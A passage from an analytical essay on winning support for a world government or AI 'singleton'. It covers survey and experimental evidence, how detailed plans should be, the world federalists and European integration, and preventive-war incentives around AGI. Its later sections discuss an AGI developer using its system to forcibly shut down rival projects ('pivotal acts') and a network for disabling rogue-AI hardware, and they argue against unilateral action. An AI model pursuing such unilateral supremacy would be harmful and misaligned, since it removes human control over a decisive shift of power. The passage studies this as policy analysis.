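- In the third, students imagined either an ideal week ahead or simply the coming week. The first group felt less energetic straight away (2.27 against 3.00). A week later they also reported having coped less well with it (5.74 against 6.57 on a seven-point scale).

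In a fourth experiment, with 80 students, a fantasy reduced energy more when it concerned a pressing need. This is slightly worrying for movements, since it suggests that the more people want a goal, the more daydreaming about it would relax them.

The effects are not strong evidence on their own. Several results in the first three experiments were only just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, and such results often shrink when the work is repeated. Of the 49 students who began the third experiment, 9 did not return, and more of these were from the fantasy group. In a later review, Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) still hold that positive fantasies reduce the body's mobilisation of energy, but this judgement comes from the same research group. Findings about shoes and essay prizes also may not apply to world politics.

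The results are also easier to reconcile with the utopia experiments than they seem. A person who imagines an ideal week can enjoy it as if it had already happened, whereas a person asked to describe an ideal society will probably think about how the real one falls short, and that comparison seems to turn an ideal into a goal. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics* (Kashima and Fernando, 2020) likewise describes supplying an alternative to the present as the most basic function of utopian thinking. If this is right, an account of a singleton that dwells on how wonderful life will be is more likely to produce daydreaming than one that keeps pointing out what is wrong now.

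### Which visions motivate people

The content of a vision also affects whether it motivates people. In experiments reported by Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues in *Greens or Space Invaders*, people wrote about either an environmentally friendly utopia or a science-fiction one. According to Fernando's summary in *Imagining Our Future*, the green utopia made people more willing to change their society and behave in environmentally friendly ways, while the science-fiction utopia did not. People expected the green society to be warmer, more peaceful and more democratic. They also felt more able to help bring it about, which partly explained their greater motivation.

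*Collective futures* (Bain et al., 2013) reports correlational studies in which people imagined society in 2050 after changes such as successful action on climate change. Participants' support for a change today was most consistently associated with expecting it to make people kinder and more moral. Expectations of more advanced technology or less crime predicted support much less reliably.

Advocates of a singleton face two disadvantages in winning supporters. Their goal looks much more like science fiction than like a green village, and Fernando notes that people already expect future societies to become more technological but less warm and moral. It is also hard to see what an ordinary person could do to bring a singleton about, whereas everyone knows how to start recycling, even though it may achieve little. A vision of a world federation, with citizens who vote and local groups who campaign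 for it, would probably win more supporters than a vision of a benevolent machine, even if the machine would govern more competently.

A vision may still help people already working for a cause. *What could be?*, a study of the contents of people's utopias, cites research by Bird and colleagues in which utopian thinking reduced exhaustion among supporters of climate justice but did not change how much collective action they took. Campaigns for large goals last for decades, so preventing burnout would be useful even if the vision recruited nobody.

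### What people say about a world government

None of these experiments concerned world government, but a large survey did. In *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, Ghassim and Pauli (2024) surveyed almost 42,000 people in 17 countries that together contain 54% of the world's population. The main surveys took place between 2018 and 2021. They randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the proposal, so they could attribute differences between the groups' answers to the wording.

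One group read only about the idea of a world government, which Ghassim and Pauli left vague so that people could read their own hopes and fears into it. A second group read that it would be democratic, with people everywhere represented through "free and fair elections or other ways of citizen participation". A third read that it would have the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change, poverty and peace, while national governments kept control of everything else. A fourth read that it would be both democratic and limited to global issues. In 2021 the researchers added two more versions, which used the coronavirus pandemic as the example of a global issue.

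Respondents chose from six answers, from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support", with no neutral option. The table gives the share in favour, first counting every country equally and then weighting countries by population:

| Version | Countries equal | By population |
|---|---|---|
| World government, nothing more said | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
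| Limited to issues like the pandemic | 64% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |
| Democratic and limited to issues like the pandemic | 72% | 74% |

A few words of description turned a narrow majority against the idea into a two-thirds majority in favour. Mentioning democracy had almost the same effect as mentioning limited powers, and mentioning both did only slightly better than either alone. The pandemic versions are harder to compare with the rest because the researchers used them in only ten countries, which did not include the three least supportive in the survey.

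The description seems to have worked partly by ruling out frightening interpretations. With countries weighted equally, 19% of respondents strongly opposed the vague version, compared with 9% for the democratic and limited one. People who hear "world government" may imagine an emperor, and be reassured to learn that there will be elections and that national parliaments will still control areas such as schools. Strong support also rose, from 9% to 17%, but the most common answer to the fuller version was "somewhat support", at 28%. These results suggest that many people don't mind the idea but far fewer might act to support it.

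The strength of support varied greatly between countries with similar totals. In China, 71% favoured the democratic and limited version, but only 6% did so strongly. In India, about 80% favoured it, 34% strongly.

Every country except the United States had a majority for the democratic and limited version, although support was only 56% in Russia and 58% in Argentina. Among Americans who answered, 70% rejected the vague version and 55% rejected the democratic and limited one. Twice as many opposed the latter strongly (24%) as supported it strongly (12%). Nearly a third of the American sample did not answer, compared with 1% or less in almost every other country. Britain also had many missing answers, but the polling company there offered a "don't know" option.

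Even American opposition may depend on wording. Ghassim and Pauli cite surveys in which most Americans supported a "supranational organization" that could make binding decisions on global problems, which sounds much like a world government with limited powers. Many Americans may dislike the term "world government" more than the institution itself, and they might change their minds about such an organization if an opponent called it a world government.

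In general, support was higher in countries that were poorer, less free, less powerful or more populous. With countries weighted equally, 74% of people in partly free and unfree countries supported the fullest version, against 64% in free ones. People in less free countries may hope that a world government would give them rights their own governments don't, while people in rich democracies may have more to lose. Seventeen countries are too few to separate these explanations, since rich countries also tend to be free. People in authoritarian states may also answer political questions cautiously, so the comparison may be unreliable.

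### From approval to action

The survey is good evidence that world government is more popular than most scholars assume, at least if the proposal is democratic and limited. It is much weaker evidence that people would work to create one. Respondents did not have to pay anything, hear a counterargument or choose between world government and something they wanted more. The wording also left out taxes, armies and whether a country could leave.

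Research on international redistribution suggests that this sort of approval can be sincere and still have little effect. *Public international redistribution in high income countries* (2025), a World Inequality Lab working paper, discusses experiments by Fabre and colleagues on a global climate scheme that would cost rich countries money. Fabre's team used a list experiment, in which people say how many statements they agree with but not which ones, to check whether people in the United States and four Western European countries exaggerated their support to look good. They found no sign that people did. Yet politicians hardly ever advocate international redistribution, and it is rarely part of public debate. World government had famous advocates after the Second World War, including Einstein and Bertrand Russell, but Ghassim and Pauli think it now seems further away than it did then.

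A singleton would also have to be more powerful than any world government described in the survey. Respondents who liked a world government that left most matters to national governments might object strongly to one that no coalition of nations could ever remove. The survey therefore provides some evidence about support for a democratic federation with limited powers, very little about support for an alliance of great powers, and almost none about support for rule by a machine.

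Enthusiasm for a world government is often highest in countries whose consent matters less. Such a government would be very hard to found against the wishes of the United States, whose citizens liked the idea least. Approval in Kenya or Colombia might help make it legitimate once it existed, but would do little to bring in the most powerful states.

Public opinion does sometimes move a powerful government quickly. Dafoe gives the example of Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. The Eisenhower administration knew about Soviet progress, didn't want a space race and tried to persuade Americans that the launch was unimportant. The public disagreed, and within months the United States had changed its technology policy and was setting up the research agency now called DARPA. But Americans were reacting to a rival's success that they could follow in the news, and their reaction led to more competition.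 An advocate of a singleton would need similar public pressure on governments to give up power, and neither the survey nor the experiments give much reason to expect a description alone to produce it.

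## How the amount of detail affects the size of a coalition

The amount of detail in a description of a future order affects who supports it. Detail makes a goal more credible, because it shows that somebody has thought about the obvious problems. It also helps supporters coordinate, because they know what they are all working for. But each clause gives someone a reason to leave. A person who likes the idea of world government may reconsider on learning that it would regulate immigration, or that India would have as many votes as the United States. Two well-known federalist plans, of 1948 and 1958, contained these provisions.

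### An example with ten clauses

Suppose that 10,000 people like the general idea, and that 2% of them, or 200, would spend time or money on it. The organisers then publish a plan with ten clauses. Each clause puts off 5% of the remaining supporters, and people's views of the different clauses are unrelated, so about 60% of the original supporters stay (0.95 to the power 10). If the detail also raises the share of supporters who act from 2% to 5%, the campaign has 299 active supporters, about 50% more than before, although its total support has fallen by about 40%. This change helps a campaign that needs volunteers but hurts one that has to win a referendum.

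These percentages are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If each clause loses 10% of supporters, only 174 active supporters remain, fewer than the vague version had. The break-even loss is about 8.8% per clause. If each clause loses 5%, the plan can have up to 17 clauses and still do better than the vague version, assuming the extra clauses don't change people's willingness to act.

Objections are usually related, though. Someone who rejects a world army because it infringes national sovereignty will probably reject world taxes for the same reason. At one extreme, the same 500 people object to all ten clauses, so the first clause loses all of them and the other nine lose no one else. At the other extreme, each clause offends a different 500 people, and the coalition loses 5,000.

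| How the objections overlap | Supporters left | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|
| No plan, so no objections | 10,000 | 200 |
| The same people object to every clause | 9,500 | 475 |
| Objections are unrelated | 5,987 | 299 |
| Nobody objects to more than one clause | 5,000 | 250 |

Adding detail therefore loses fewer supporters when the same people object to several clauses. It does much more damage when the objectors are the people who would have done the work. In the example, 500 of the original 10,000 would act for a detailed plan they liked. Keen people often have strong opinions, so each clause might drive away 15% of those remaining. After ten clauses, only 98 would be left, about half as many as would act for the vague version.

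Detail is riskier for a treaty between governments than for a movement, because a movement can lose 40% of its supporters and carry on, but a world order can't easily do without a great power. If five powers must each accept ten clauses, and each has an independent 95% chance of accepting any one of them, the chance that they all accept every clause is 0.95 to the power 50, or about 8%. Correlation between their decisions raises that chance here too, but an amount of detail that suits a movement may still prevent a treaty.

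### The case for leaving things unsaid

People can often agree on what to do without agreeing why. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how participants in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without settling fundamental principles. When they disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Similarly, governments could agree to ban a weapon even if one thought all war was wrong and another only wanted to save money. Sunstein's lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* extend the idea to democratic politics, and open with John Stuart Mill's remark that people who differ about the ultimate standard often agree about secondary ends.

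Sunstein (2007), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, also describes agreements on abstract phrases, such as "freedom of speech", that people accept without having settled how to apply them. He thinks these are crucial to making a constitution, while agreements on particulars are crucial to life under an existing one.

In a plan for a world order, it seems much safer to leave out the philosophical reasons for its principles than the details of how they apply. Someone will eventually have to decide what counts as a threat to peace, but nobody ever needs to settle whether peace is good because God commands it or because it makes people happy.

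*Incomplete Ideal Theory* (Berg 2019) applies Sunstein's method to accounts of the ideal society, which seem unable to cope with disagreement about how to make progress. Berg argues that if theorists stop claiming their ideal is complete, people can use partial agreements to improve society over time.

Karl Marx said little about how a future socialist society would work. When a reviewer complained that *Capital* only criticised existing society, Marx used the afterword to the second German edition (1873) to mock the idea that he should have written recipes for the cook-shops of the future. He expected workers to develop their own institutions as circumstances changed. The lack of detail also let reformers and revolutionaries belong to the same socialist parties for decades while imagining quite different kinds of socialism. Marx was more specific about the near future. The *Communist Manifesto*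 (1848), which he wrote with Friedrich Engels, lists ten immediate measures, including a graduated income tax and free schooling.

Drafters of national constitutions leave some questions open on purpose. Ginsburg and Dixon (2011), in *Deciding not to decide*, study "by law" clauses, which name a subject and leave the legislature to settle it. They checked 981 constitutions for 120 subjects and found that 579 (59%) left at least one to ordinary law. Those 579 left nearly four on average, and El Salvador's 1944 constitution left 18. The average number of such clauses rose from 1.56 in constitutions that came into force before 1919 to 3.50 in those that have come into force since the Second World War.

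Ginsburg and Dixon explain this by the effect of deferral on decision costs and error costs. Decision costs are the time and effort needed to reach agreement, which rise when negotiators hide information, hold out for better terms or feel strongly about old grievances. Deferral reduces them because the negotiators can discuss a question in general terms, with less at stake. Error costs are the harm from choosing wrongly. Deferral reduces these because the legislature will know more and can change an ordinary law more easily than a constitution.

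A deferred clause should therefore lose fewer supporters than a settled one, while still showing that the drafters have noticed the problem. Deferral works less well for a world order. Most citizens know roughly what a national parliament is like, so they can guess what it will do with the questions they leave to it. People who don't know who would sit in a world legislature won't be reassured to hear that it will decide about taxes.

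### Experiments with vague candidates

The most relevant experiments concern politicians. Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, surveyed 1,001 Americans in August 2007. Respondents first gave their own view of government services on a seven-step scale, from a large increase to a large decrease. They then chose between pairs of candidates, one who took a single position, such as a medium increase, and one who covered three neighbouring positions, for example by promising to increase services without saying how much.

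Vagueness did the candidates almost no harm. Across all the pairs, respondents chose the vague candidate about half the time. Tomz and Van Houweling also compared each person's choice with the one they made when a precise candidate stood at the middle of the vague candidate's range. Being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points when there were no party labels, which could easily be chance, and 2.1 points when there were. The gain was largest among the candidate's own party, at 5.3 points, and absent among supporters of the other party.

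The reason seems to be that respondents were optimistic about vague candidates from their own party. They guessed that such a candidate stood about a third of a step closer to them than the middle of the range, but they didn't assume the worst about a vague opponent. People who already belong to a movement may likewise assume that whatever it leaves unspecified will match what they want.

World government has no such loyal party among the general public. Without party labels, only 32% of respondents chose the vague candidate when the precise one stood exactly in the middle of the vague one's range. The vague candidates were also not very vague, since respondents could see which three steps they covered. "World government" is a much vaguer phrase, and Ghassim and Pauli's respondents liked the idea better with a few details added. Tiemann (2025) argues in *Vote choice under certainty, risk,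 uncertainty* that choices between known risks are not an adequate model of real elections. That must be even more true of a choice between world orders.

Vagueness doesn't always help real politicians either. In *Medicare for All, Some, or None*, Simas ran an experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care during the 2020 presidential campaign. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren, among some respondents.

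A more serious limitation is that preferring one candidate to another is only a form of approval. Krupnikov and Ryan (2017), in *Choice vs. Action*, treat preferring a candidate and paying to vote for one as separate outcomes, since a person may prefer a candidate without paying to vote. If vagueness attracts support but doesn't lead people to put in effort, it would increase the number of sympathisers in the example above 10,000 but leave the number who act at 200.

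### When the question comes back

Somebody eventually has to settle most of these questions. A voter who wants a large increase in services and another who wants a small one can both support a candidate who promises "an increase", and each may expect their own version. At least one of them will be disappointed after the election. The optimism that made the vague promise attractive also makes the disappointment worse, and people may feel cheated even if the candidate never lied.

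Marx's followers had this experience on a large scale. They argued for decades about whether socialism would come through parliament or revolution, and after 1917 the dispute split them into socialist and communist parties. The Bolsheviks had taken power with very little guidance from Marx on how to run an economy. They requisitioned grain from the peasants during the civil war and then, in 1921, partly returned to markets. A detailed plan from Marx in 1873 might not have helped them much, and it might also have kept the movement small.

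Ginsburg and Dixon warn that deferral can also fail because legislatures may have too much to do, or may never get round to the questions that the drafters left them. Courts face a similar danger when they put off politically explosive rulings. Delay can succeed, but Dixon and Issacharoff (2016), in *Living to Fight Another Day*, also consider the risks when it "simply postpones an inevitable conflict".

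Many world federalists took the American constitution of 1787 as their model. Its drafters left the future of slavery largely unsettled, and the dispute ended in civil war. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr., whom Yoder quotes in *The United World Federalists*, thought American unity owed more to that war than to the Constitution. But if the delegates had insisted on settling the question of slavery in 1787, they might not have formed a union at all.

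Deciding the details later may allow time to gain knowledge and trust, but it is much riskier if people can't leave once the details are settled. A party member who discovers what the party's slogan really meant can resign, which would be impossible under a singleton. People should therefore want more detail about a permanent order than about an ordinary reform, at least on the points that would be hardest to change.

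### The world federalists

The American world federalists of the 1940s disagreed about how much to specify. Five groups merged in February 1947 to form the United World Federalists. They chose a limited aim and put it in the full name, which ended "For World Government With Limited Powers Adequate To Prevent War". According to Yoder, the five groups had about 18,000 members in total when they merged. By 1949 the organisation had 45,000 members in 720 local chapters. Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* (2004) puts the peak that year at 47,000.

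Many more people approved of federalism than became members. In a Roper poll of 1948, 63% of Americans wanted their country to take the lead in turning the United Nations into a strong federation. That autumn, Connecticut's voters endorsed the federalist position in a referendum by 130,548 to 11,467. The members, who paid three dollars a year, were only about three in every 10,000 Americans.

In 1949, 111 members of the House of Representatives, including John F. Kennedy, and 22 senators also sponsored resolutions in favour of a world federation. The House resolution would have declared that developing the UN into a world federation should be a fundamental objective of American foreign policy, but it did not specify the federation's powers or a date for creating it. A resolution the previous year had contained a more definite request, for the president to call the review conference provided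 for in the UN Charter. Politicians risked little by supporting the 1949 version, so the long list of sponsors is weak evidence that Congress would have accepted an actual constitution.

The federalists disagreed about which powers a world government should have. Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer, was a "minimalist" who thought nations would give up only the powers needed to keep the peace. Giuseppe Antonio Borgese, a professor of literature at the University of Chicago, was a "maximalist". He argued that injustice was the underlying cause of the crisis, and that a government concerned only with security would be a world police state.

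Borgese was a leading member of a committee under Robert Hutchins, the university's chancellor, that spent nearly two years writing a world constitution. During that time, the aviator Charles Lindbergh, who had campaigned against American entry into the Second World War, telephoned Hutchins to ask what world government was. "If I knew, I might be for it," he said, Time reported, and Hutchins told him to call back in about two years.

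The committee published its draft in March 1948. Voters would elect one delegate for every million people, and the delegates would choose a president and a legislative council. The federation could levy taxes, issue money, regulate trade and migration, plan economic development and supervise changes to borders. Readers could now see what world government would involve, and they had many specific provisions to object to. Rosenboim recounts in *Law, peace, and world order* that the jurist Hans Kelsen criticised the draft, although he regarded a world state as a means to peace. A much later review in Lawfare calls the draft almost comically Western and criticises its use of unelected experts to restrain the voters.

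Federalists also disagreed about membership. Most wanted every country to join, including the Soviet Union. Clarence Streit, whose book *Union Now* (1939) had done much to start the movement, wanted to begin with the democracies. Lent (1955) observes in *The Development of United World Federalist Thought and Policy* that people who wanted universal membership tended to want minimal powers for the federation, while those who would start with a few countries tended to want more.

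This is the correlation from the ten-clause example. Suppose that 60% of federalists want few powers and universal membership, and 40% want many powers and a union of democracies. A plan with few powers and universal membership keeps the support of 60% of them, whereas it would have kept only 36% if the two opinions had been unrelated. But a plan with many powers and universal membership keeps none of them, because it takes one item from each package. Real opinions were less neatly divided, but the Chicago committee chose roughly this last combination.

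### Why the federalists declined

The United World Federalists still had about 40,000 members in 1951. Within five years, membership fell to 17,000 and annual income fell from over $180,000 to about $65,000.

The dispute over detail doesn't explain the timing of this collapse. Federalists were already arguing about powers and membership while the organisation was growing, and it kept growing after the Chicago draft appeared. The disagreements did some harm, though probably little compared with what followed. One student group stayed out of the 1947 merger because it preferred a popularly elected constitutional convention to reform of the UN. Congress also heard several rival plans, and Time describes an increasingly sceptical audience.

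The Cold War is a better explanation for the failure to achieve a federation. A summary of Baratta's two volumes calls it the "principal explanation" and dates its start to 1947. The Soviet Union had never endorsed the movement, and it had reason to fear a world legislature without a veto, since the United States could count on many more votes. Better drafting would hardly have solved this problem. Even the detailed plan that Clark and the lawyer Louis Sohn published in 1958 would have given the Soviet Union only 30 of the 625 representatives, the same number as the United States.

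However, the Cold War had begun two years before membership peaked, so it doesn't explain by itself why members left when they did. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, and domestic anti-communism fit the dates better. That year, witnesses told a Senate committee that the United World Federalists were subversive, and state legislatures began to withdraw their endorsements. These opponents rejected any transfer of national sovereignty, so they would have opposed both the minimal plan and the maximal one. Yoder writes that federalists never settled their argument about whether to proceed by small steps, because it was "overwhelmed by nationalistic opposition".

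Yoder also thinks the federalists weakened themselves by retreating from their principles. In 1950 they reaffirmed that every country should belong, but in 1951 they accepted a partial federation in case the Soviet Union refused to join. Norman Cousins, who became their president in 1952, later said the organisation was strongest when its message was purest. He may be right, but it is also easier for a movement to keep its message pure when it is popular. The members who left after 1951 might have been disappointed by the retreat or frightened by the accusations, and the membership figures can't show which.

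The detailed plans came too late to test the best argument for them. The Chicago committee finished its work in July 1947, a few months after President Truman had announced a policy of containing communism. Clark and Sohn published their plan in 1958. Baratta, in *The Clark-Sohn Plan*, calls it a very late response to the opportunity of 1945, though he says it contributed substantially to the later disarmament movement. The federalists had their greatest public support before they had a finished design. An earlier design would at least have let them find out whether any government was interested.

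### Coal, steel and a distant federation

World federalists and European federalists decided to split at Montreux, Switzerland, in the summer of 1947, according to *Why Supranational Federalism* (2025). The Europeans were much more successful, and they are the usual example of what people can achieve by leaving their final goal vague.

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed to put French and German coal and steel under a common High Authority, which other European countries could join. He called the plan a first step towards a European federation, but did not say what the federation would look like. "Europe will not be made all at once, or according to a single plan," he said. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a treaty in April 1951. Its 100 articles set out the first step in great detail, covering such matters as prices,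 subsidies and cartels.

This division of detail suited people with different motives. The French government wanted secure supplies of German coal, the West German government wanted to be treated as an equal, and federalists wanted a first step towards federation. They could work together while disagreeing about the eventual federation because nobody had asked them to approve one.

The French government required every participant to accept in advance that the High Authority's decisions would be binding, and it would not negotiate on this one principle. Britain, the largest coal producer in Western Europe, refused and stayed out. Insisting on the principle made the coalition smaller, but without it the six countries that joined would have had little more than another committee that any government could ignore.

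Altiero Spinelli and Ernesto Rossi wrote the Ventotene Manifesto in 1941 on the island where Mussolini's government had confined them. They argued that the first task after the war was to create a European federation with its own army, and they wanted a revolutionary movement to do this before people returned to their old national loyalties. They also tied the federation to socialist reforms of property, which gave liberals and conservatives another reason to object. When the war ended, national governments returned and nobody founded the federation.

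The manifesto still had a long influence. As a member of the European Parliament, Spinelli later led the group that drafted a treaty on European union, which the Parliament approved in 1984 by 237 votes to 31. Governments never ratified it, but Baratta presents it as a step towards the treaties of 1986 and 1992. A plan that fails to win a mass following may still be useful to officials decades later.

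David Mitrany, a Romanian-born political theorist who worked in Britain, wanted no constitution. In *A Working Peace System* (1943) he proposed separate international agencies for shared tasks such as shipping and aviation, each with only the powers its task required. He hoped the habit of working together would gradually make war less likely. He distrusted plans for a European federation because a federation might become another large state with rivals. Schuman's plan followed Mitrany's method, known as functionalism, but kept Spinelli's goal of a federation.

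It is hard to tell whether naming the goal helped. It gave federalists a reason to care about a dull scheme for steel, but it also caused trouble later. The Treaty of Rome (1957) committed its members to "an ever closer union", which each could interpret as it liked. When Britain joined in 1973, many of its citizens believed they had joined a common market. In February 2016 the British government negotiated an exemption from the phrase, and four months later voters chose to leave the EU.

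Europeans who proposed more detailed plans also met resistance. In 1954 the French parliament refused to ratify a treaty for a common army, and a plan for a European political community was abandoned as a result. In 2005 French and Dutch voters rejected a long constitution for the European Union. But governments then put much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, which came into force in 2009 and wasn't called a constitution, so the detail can't have been the only obstacle.

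The contrast between Europe and the world federalists is suggestive, but it can't settle how much detail is best, because the two cases differed in too many other ways. The Cold War hindered a world federation, which needed Soviet consent, but helped a Western European one, whose members feared the Soviet Union and had American encouragement. Six neighbouring countries are also much easier to unite than the whole world. Schuman needed the approval of six parliaments, whereas the United World Federalists were trying to build a popular movement, so Europe's success is poor evidence about how to recruit volunteers.

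It is also unclear whether the vague approach reached its own goal. More than 75 years after Schuman's announcement, the European Union has a common market, a court and a currency that most of its members share, but it is not a federation. An experiment could isolate the effect of detail much better than this case can. Researchers could randomly assign people plans with two, five or ten clauses, then ask them for a donation or an evening's work instead of an opinion.

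## How an announced goal creates opponents

A government that expects a plan for the world to leave it powerless may try to stop the plan, whereas a person who dislikes one of its clauses can just stay away. The best time for the government to act is before the new order exists. A rival power can do much more to stop a plan than the opponents who called the American world federalists subversive.

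### Why a rival might act early

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) explains why sensible governments might fight one even though some peaceful deal would leave both sides better off. The state whose power is growing can't commit itself to such a deal, because once it is stronger it will be able to demand more, and nobody can hold it to the old terms.

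In a numerical example of Fearon's model, two states divide something worth 1 each year, and each values next year's share at 90% of this year's. Owning all of it for ever is then worth 10. The rising state has a 40% chance of winning a war now and a 90% chance from next year on, and a war would do 0.5 worth of damage to its rival, whoever wins. From next year, the rising state can leave its rival as little as 0.05 a year without provoking a fight, so even if the rival gets everything this year, its total is only 1.45. The rival does far better by attacking now, which gives it a 60% chance of owning everything for ever, worth 6, or 5.5 after the damage from the war.

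Both states in this model judge each other's strength and motives correctly. The declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect an invasion. Fearon's example is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq was never going to invade the United States, but it might have gained enormous influence over the price of oil. Powell (2006) finds the same mechanism in attacks that exploit the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect later bargaining, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. The common cause is a large, fast shift in power. A singleton would be an extreme case, since the losers might never get another chance to bargain.

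A simpler example shows what an announcement can do. A rival now holds 50 units of whatever it values. It expects to keep 10 if another party's singleton forms, and it can secure 30 by acting first. If it puts the chance of the singleton at p, waiting is worth

10p + 50(1 − p) = 50 − 40p,

which is less than 30 once p is above 50%. An announcement that raises p from 30% to 60% would therefore turn a rival that was content to wait into one that acts.

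The planners could promise the rival 35 units under the singleton. If the rival fully believes them, it has no reason to act, because even the worst outcome of waiting is better than the 30 units it would get by acting. If it thinks there is only an even chance that they will keep the promise, it expects 22.5 units under the singleton, and it acts once p is above about 73%.

The guarantee's credibility matters as much as its size. To remove the motive completely, the guarantee minus 10, multiplied by the chance that the planners honour it, must be at least 20. A promise of 35 is enough if the rival thinks the planners are 80% likely to honour it. At 50%, they would have to promise 50, which is everything the rival has now, and at 25% they would have to promise 90.

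War is also the most expensive response. A rival might steal the technology or race to develop its own, and either could leave it with more than 30. The last three columns of the table show how high p must be before each response is better than waiting:

| Response | Units it secures | No guarantee | Guarantee of 35, half believed | Guarantee of 35, fully believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 30 | 50% | 73% | never |
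| Steal the technology | 40 | 25% | 36% | 67% |
| Race | 45 | 12.5% | 18% | 33% |

A guarantee good enough to prevent a war may not prevent a race. A rival will presumably choose the mildest response it expects to work, and will consider an attack only when it is too far behind for milder responses to work.

The figures are invented, and real governments often hold back when a model like this predicts they will fight. The United States knew after 1945 that its atomic monopoly would end, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve it. The Soviet Union did, however, spy and race to build its own bomb, and those are the easiest responses to provoke in the table.

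### Outsiders and an AGI project

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to AI and claims that the risk of war is significant before one state develops superintelligence. Nonzero's *Trump's Dangerous AI Nationalism* similarly argues that as the race nears its end, the country in second place has a strong incentive to cripple the leader's programme by any means.

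In a note for Forethought, MacAskill and Hadshar describe how the first AGI project could become a world government. They think this prospect would make excluded countries more dangerous, because those countries might steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system), take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or launch strikes. To reduce this danger, they propose giving these countries major benefits from AGI and credible reassurances that nobody will violate their sovereignty afterwards.

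In the example, the benefits increase what the rival is offered, and the reassurances make the rival more likely to believe it will receive them. Offering enough is the easier part, because if AGI makes the world vastly richer, even a small share might be worth more to an excluded country than its whole present economy. The country could still refuse, because it may care more about its independence than its income, and if it can't enforce its claim to a share, the project could stop providing it.

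MacAskill and Hadshar are reluctant to give authoritarian countries much formal power over the project. They cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to take part. The worry is reasonable, but it limits how far the project can reassure authoritarian countries, and the ones MacAskill and Hadshar most want to exclude are also the most able to retaliate. Without a vote and its own staff inside the project, a country has to take the project's word that the others are keeping their promises, and it can't object in time if they aren't.

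Fearon mentions another way out. If states can transfer the sources of military power, the rising state may do better by giving some away. In AI, those sources could be chips and the factories that make them. MacAskill, in an essay for Forethought, suggests that democratic allies of the United States build more data centres and more advanced chip factories, because chips would limit progress early in an intelligence explosion and their makers would have bargaining power. This might reassure Japan or the Netherlands, at least until the leader could manage without them. It would not reassure China, and the United States has been trying to prevent China from getting advanced chips.

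MacAskill also suggests that China might let the United States go through the intelligence explosion alone in return for credible commitments to share power and benefits and to protect Chinese sovereignty. China would be certain of a fairly good outcome and would avoid the risk that the United States wins and then dismantles the Communist Party's rule. MacAskill calls this "a hard ask". Verification is a large part of the difficulty, because the tracking of chips and researchers he describes would show whether China was keeping its promise not to race, but China would need to know whether the United States was going to share power later.

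### Critch's case against a single decisive act

AI researchers have had a smaller version of this argument about "pivotal acts", meaning single large actions that move humanity off a dangerous path. The usual example is an AGI developer using its system to shut down every other AGI project by force. A developer that could do this would be well on the way to becoming a singleton, since it could prevent the most likely threats to its supremacy.

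In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm long before anyone is able to do so. A developer with this intention would have to hire people who could tolerate a very hostile stance towards the rest of the world. It would struggle to cooperate in good faith with other organisations, which would notice. As the team grew, its members would begin to suspect newcomers who sounded too conventional. If the team ever had the technology, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before a competitor could stop them.

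Other developers would hear about the plan, partly because staff change jobs. They would have reason to fear sabotage and even physical injury, since an attack on their hardware might go wrong. Critch expects them to race harder and take more risks. In the preventive-action model, they would also discount the first developer's promises, because they would have learned that it was aiming for supremacy and was willing to break the rules.

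Critch agrees that uncontrolled AGI projects could cause human extinction, but he thinks it is a mistake to assume that one developer must do everything itself. Before a developer has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can demonstrate to influential outsiders who had not believed in the danger. Those outsiders may then help bring in regulation. Critch would also like humanity to have some way of disabling dangerous hardware in an emergency, as long as AGI developers aren't the ones planning to build and use it.

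One reader replied that people who favour pivotal acts are imagining a world in which most other institutions aren't worried. The reader argued that telling these people it is the UN's job doesn't help if they can't persuade the UN to care, and that "Humanity should do X" is "not a plan", but agreed with Critch that advocating aggressive unilateral action has downsides. Another reader asked why a safe AGI would need to shut down its rivals when it might protect people with vaccines, deterrence and better ways to reach agreements, but later withdrew the comment.

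In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues that several states and companies could each contribute part of a large change, so that no single institution imposed it. His example is a network of devices that would use electromagnetic pulses to disable any equipment apparently running a rogue AI. One group might design the devices and others install them in different countries. He thinks trying to coordinate this would be safer and cause less alarm than having one institution impose it, but he doesn't claim that humanity would succeed.

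Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, criticized Critch's proposal, asking who would run the network, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He had used "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI systems) as his example because it sounded frightening, and he thought Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague.

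Yudkowsky seems right about the network, because a system that can disable computers in every country needs authority over every country, whether one institution builds it or ten do. But a government that helps build the network and holds some of its controls has less to fear than one that learns a foreign company is building it alone. Critch's point about who acts therefore still holds, though his example is more coercive than he makes it sound.

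His evidence is thin, however. He was mostly predicting how people would behave, and he reported with relief that no successful laboratory seemed to hold the view he was criticising. Criticism can also make it disreputable to say that a drastic act might be necessary. People who think so may then keep the view to themselves, and nobody will point out the flaws in their plans.

### Political resistance to global control of AI

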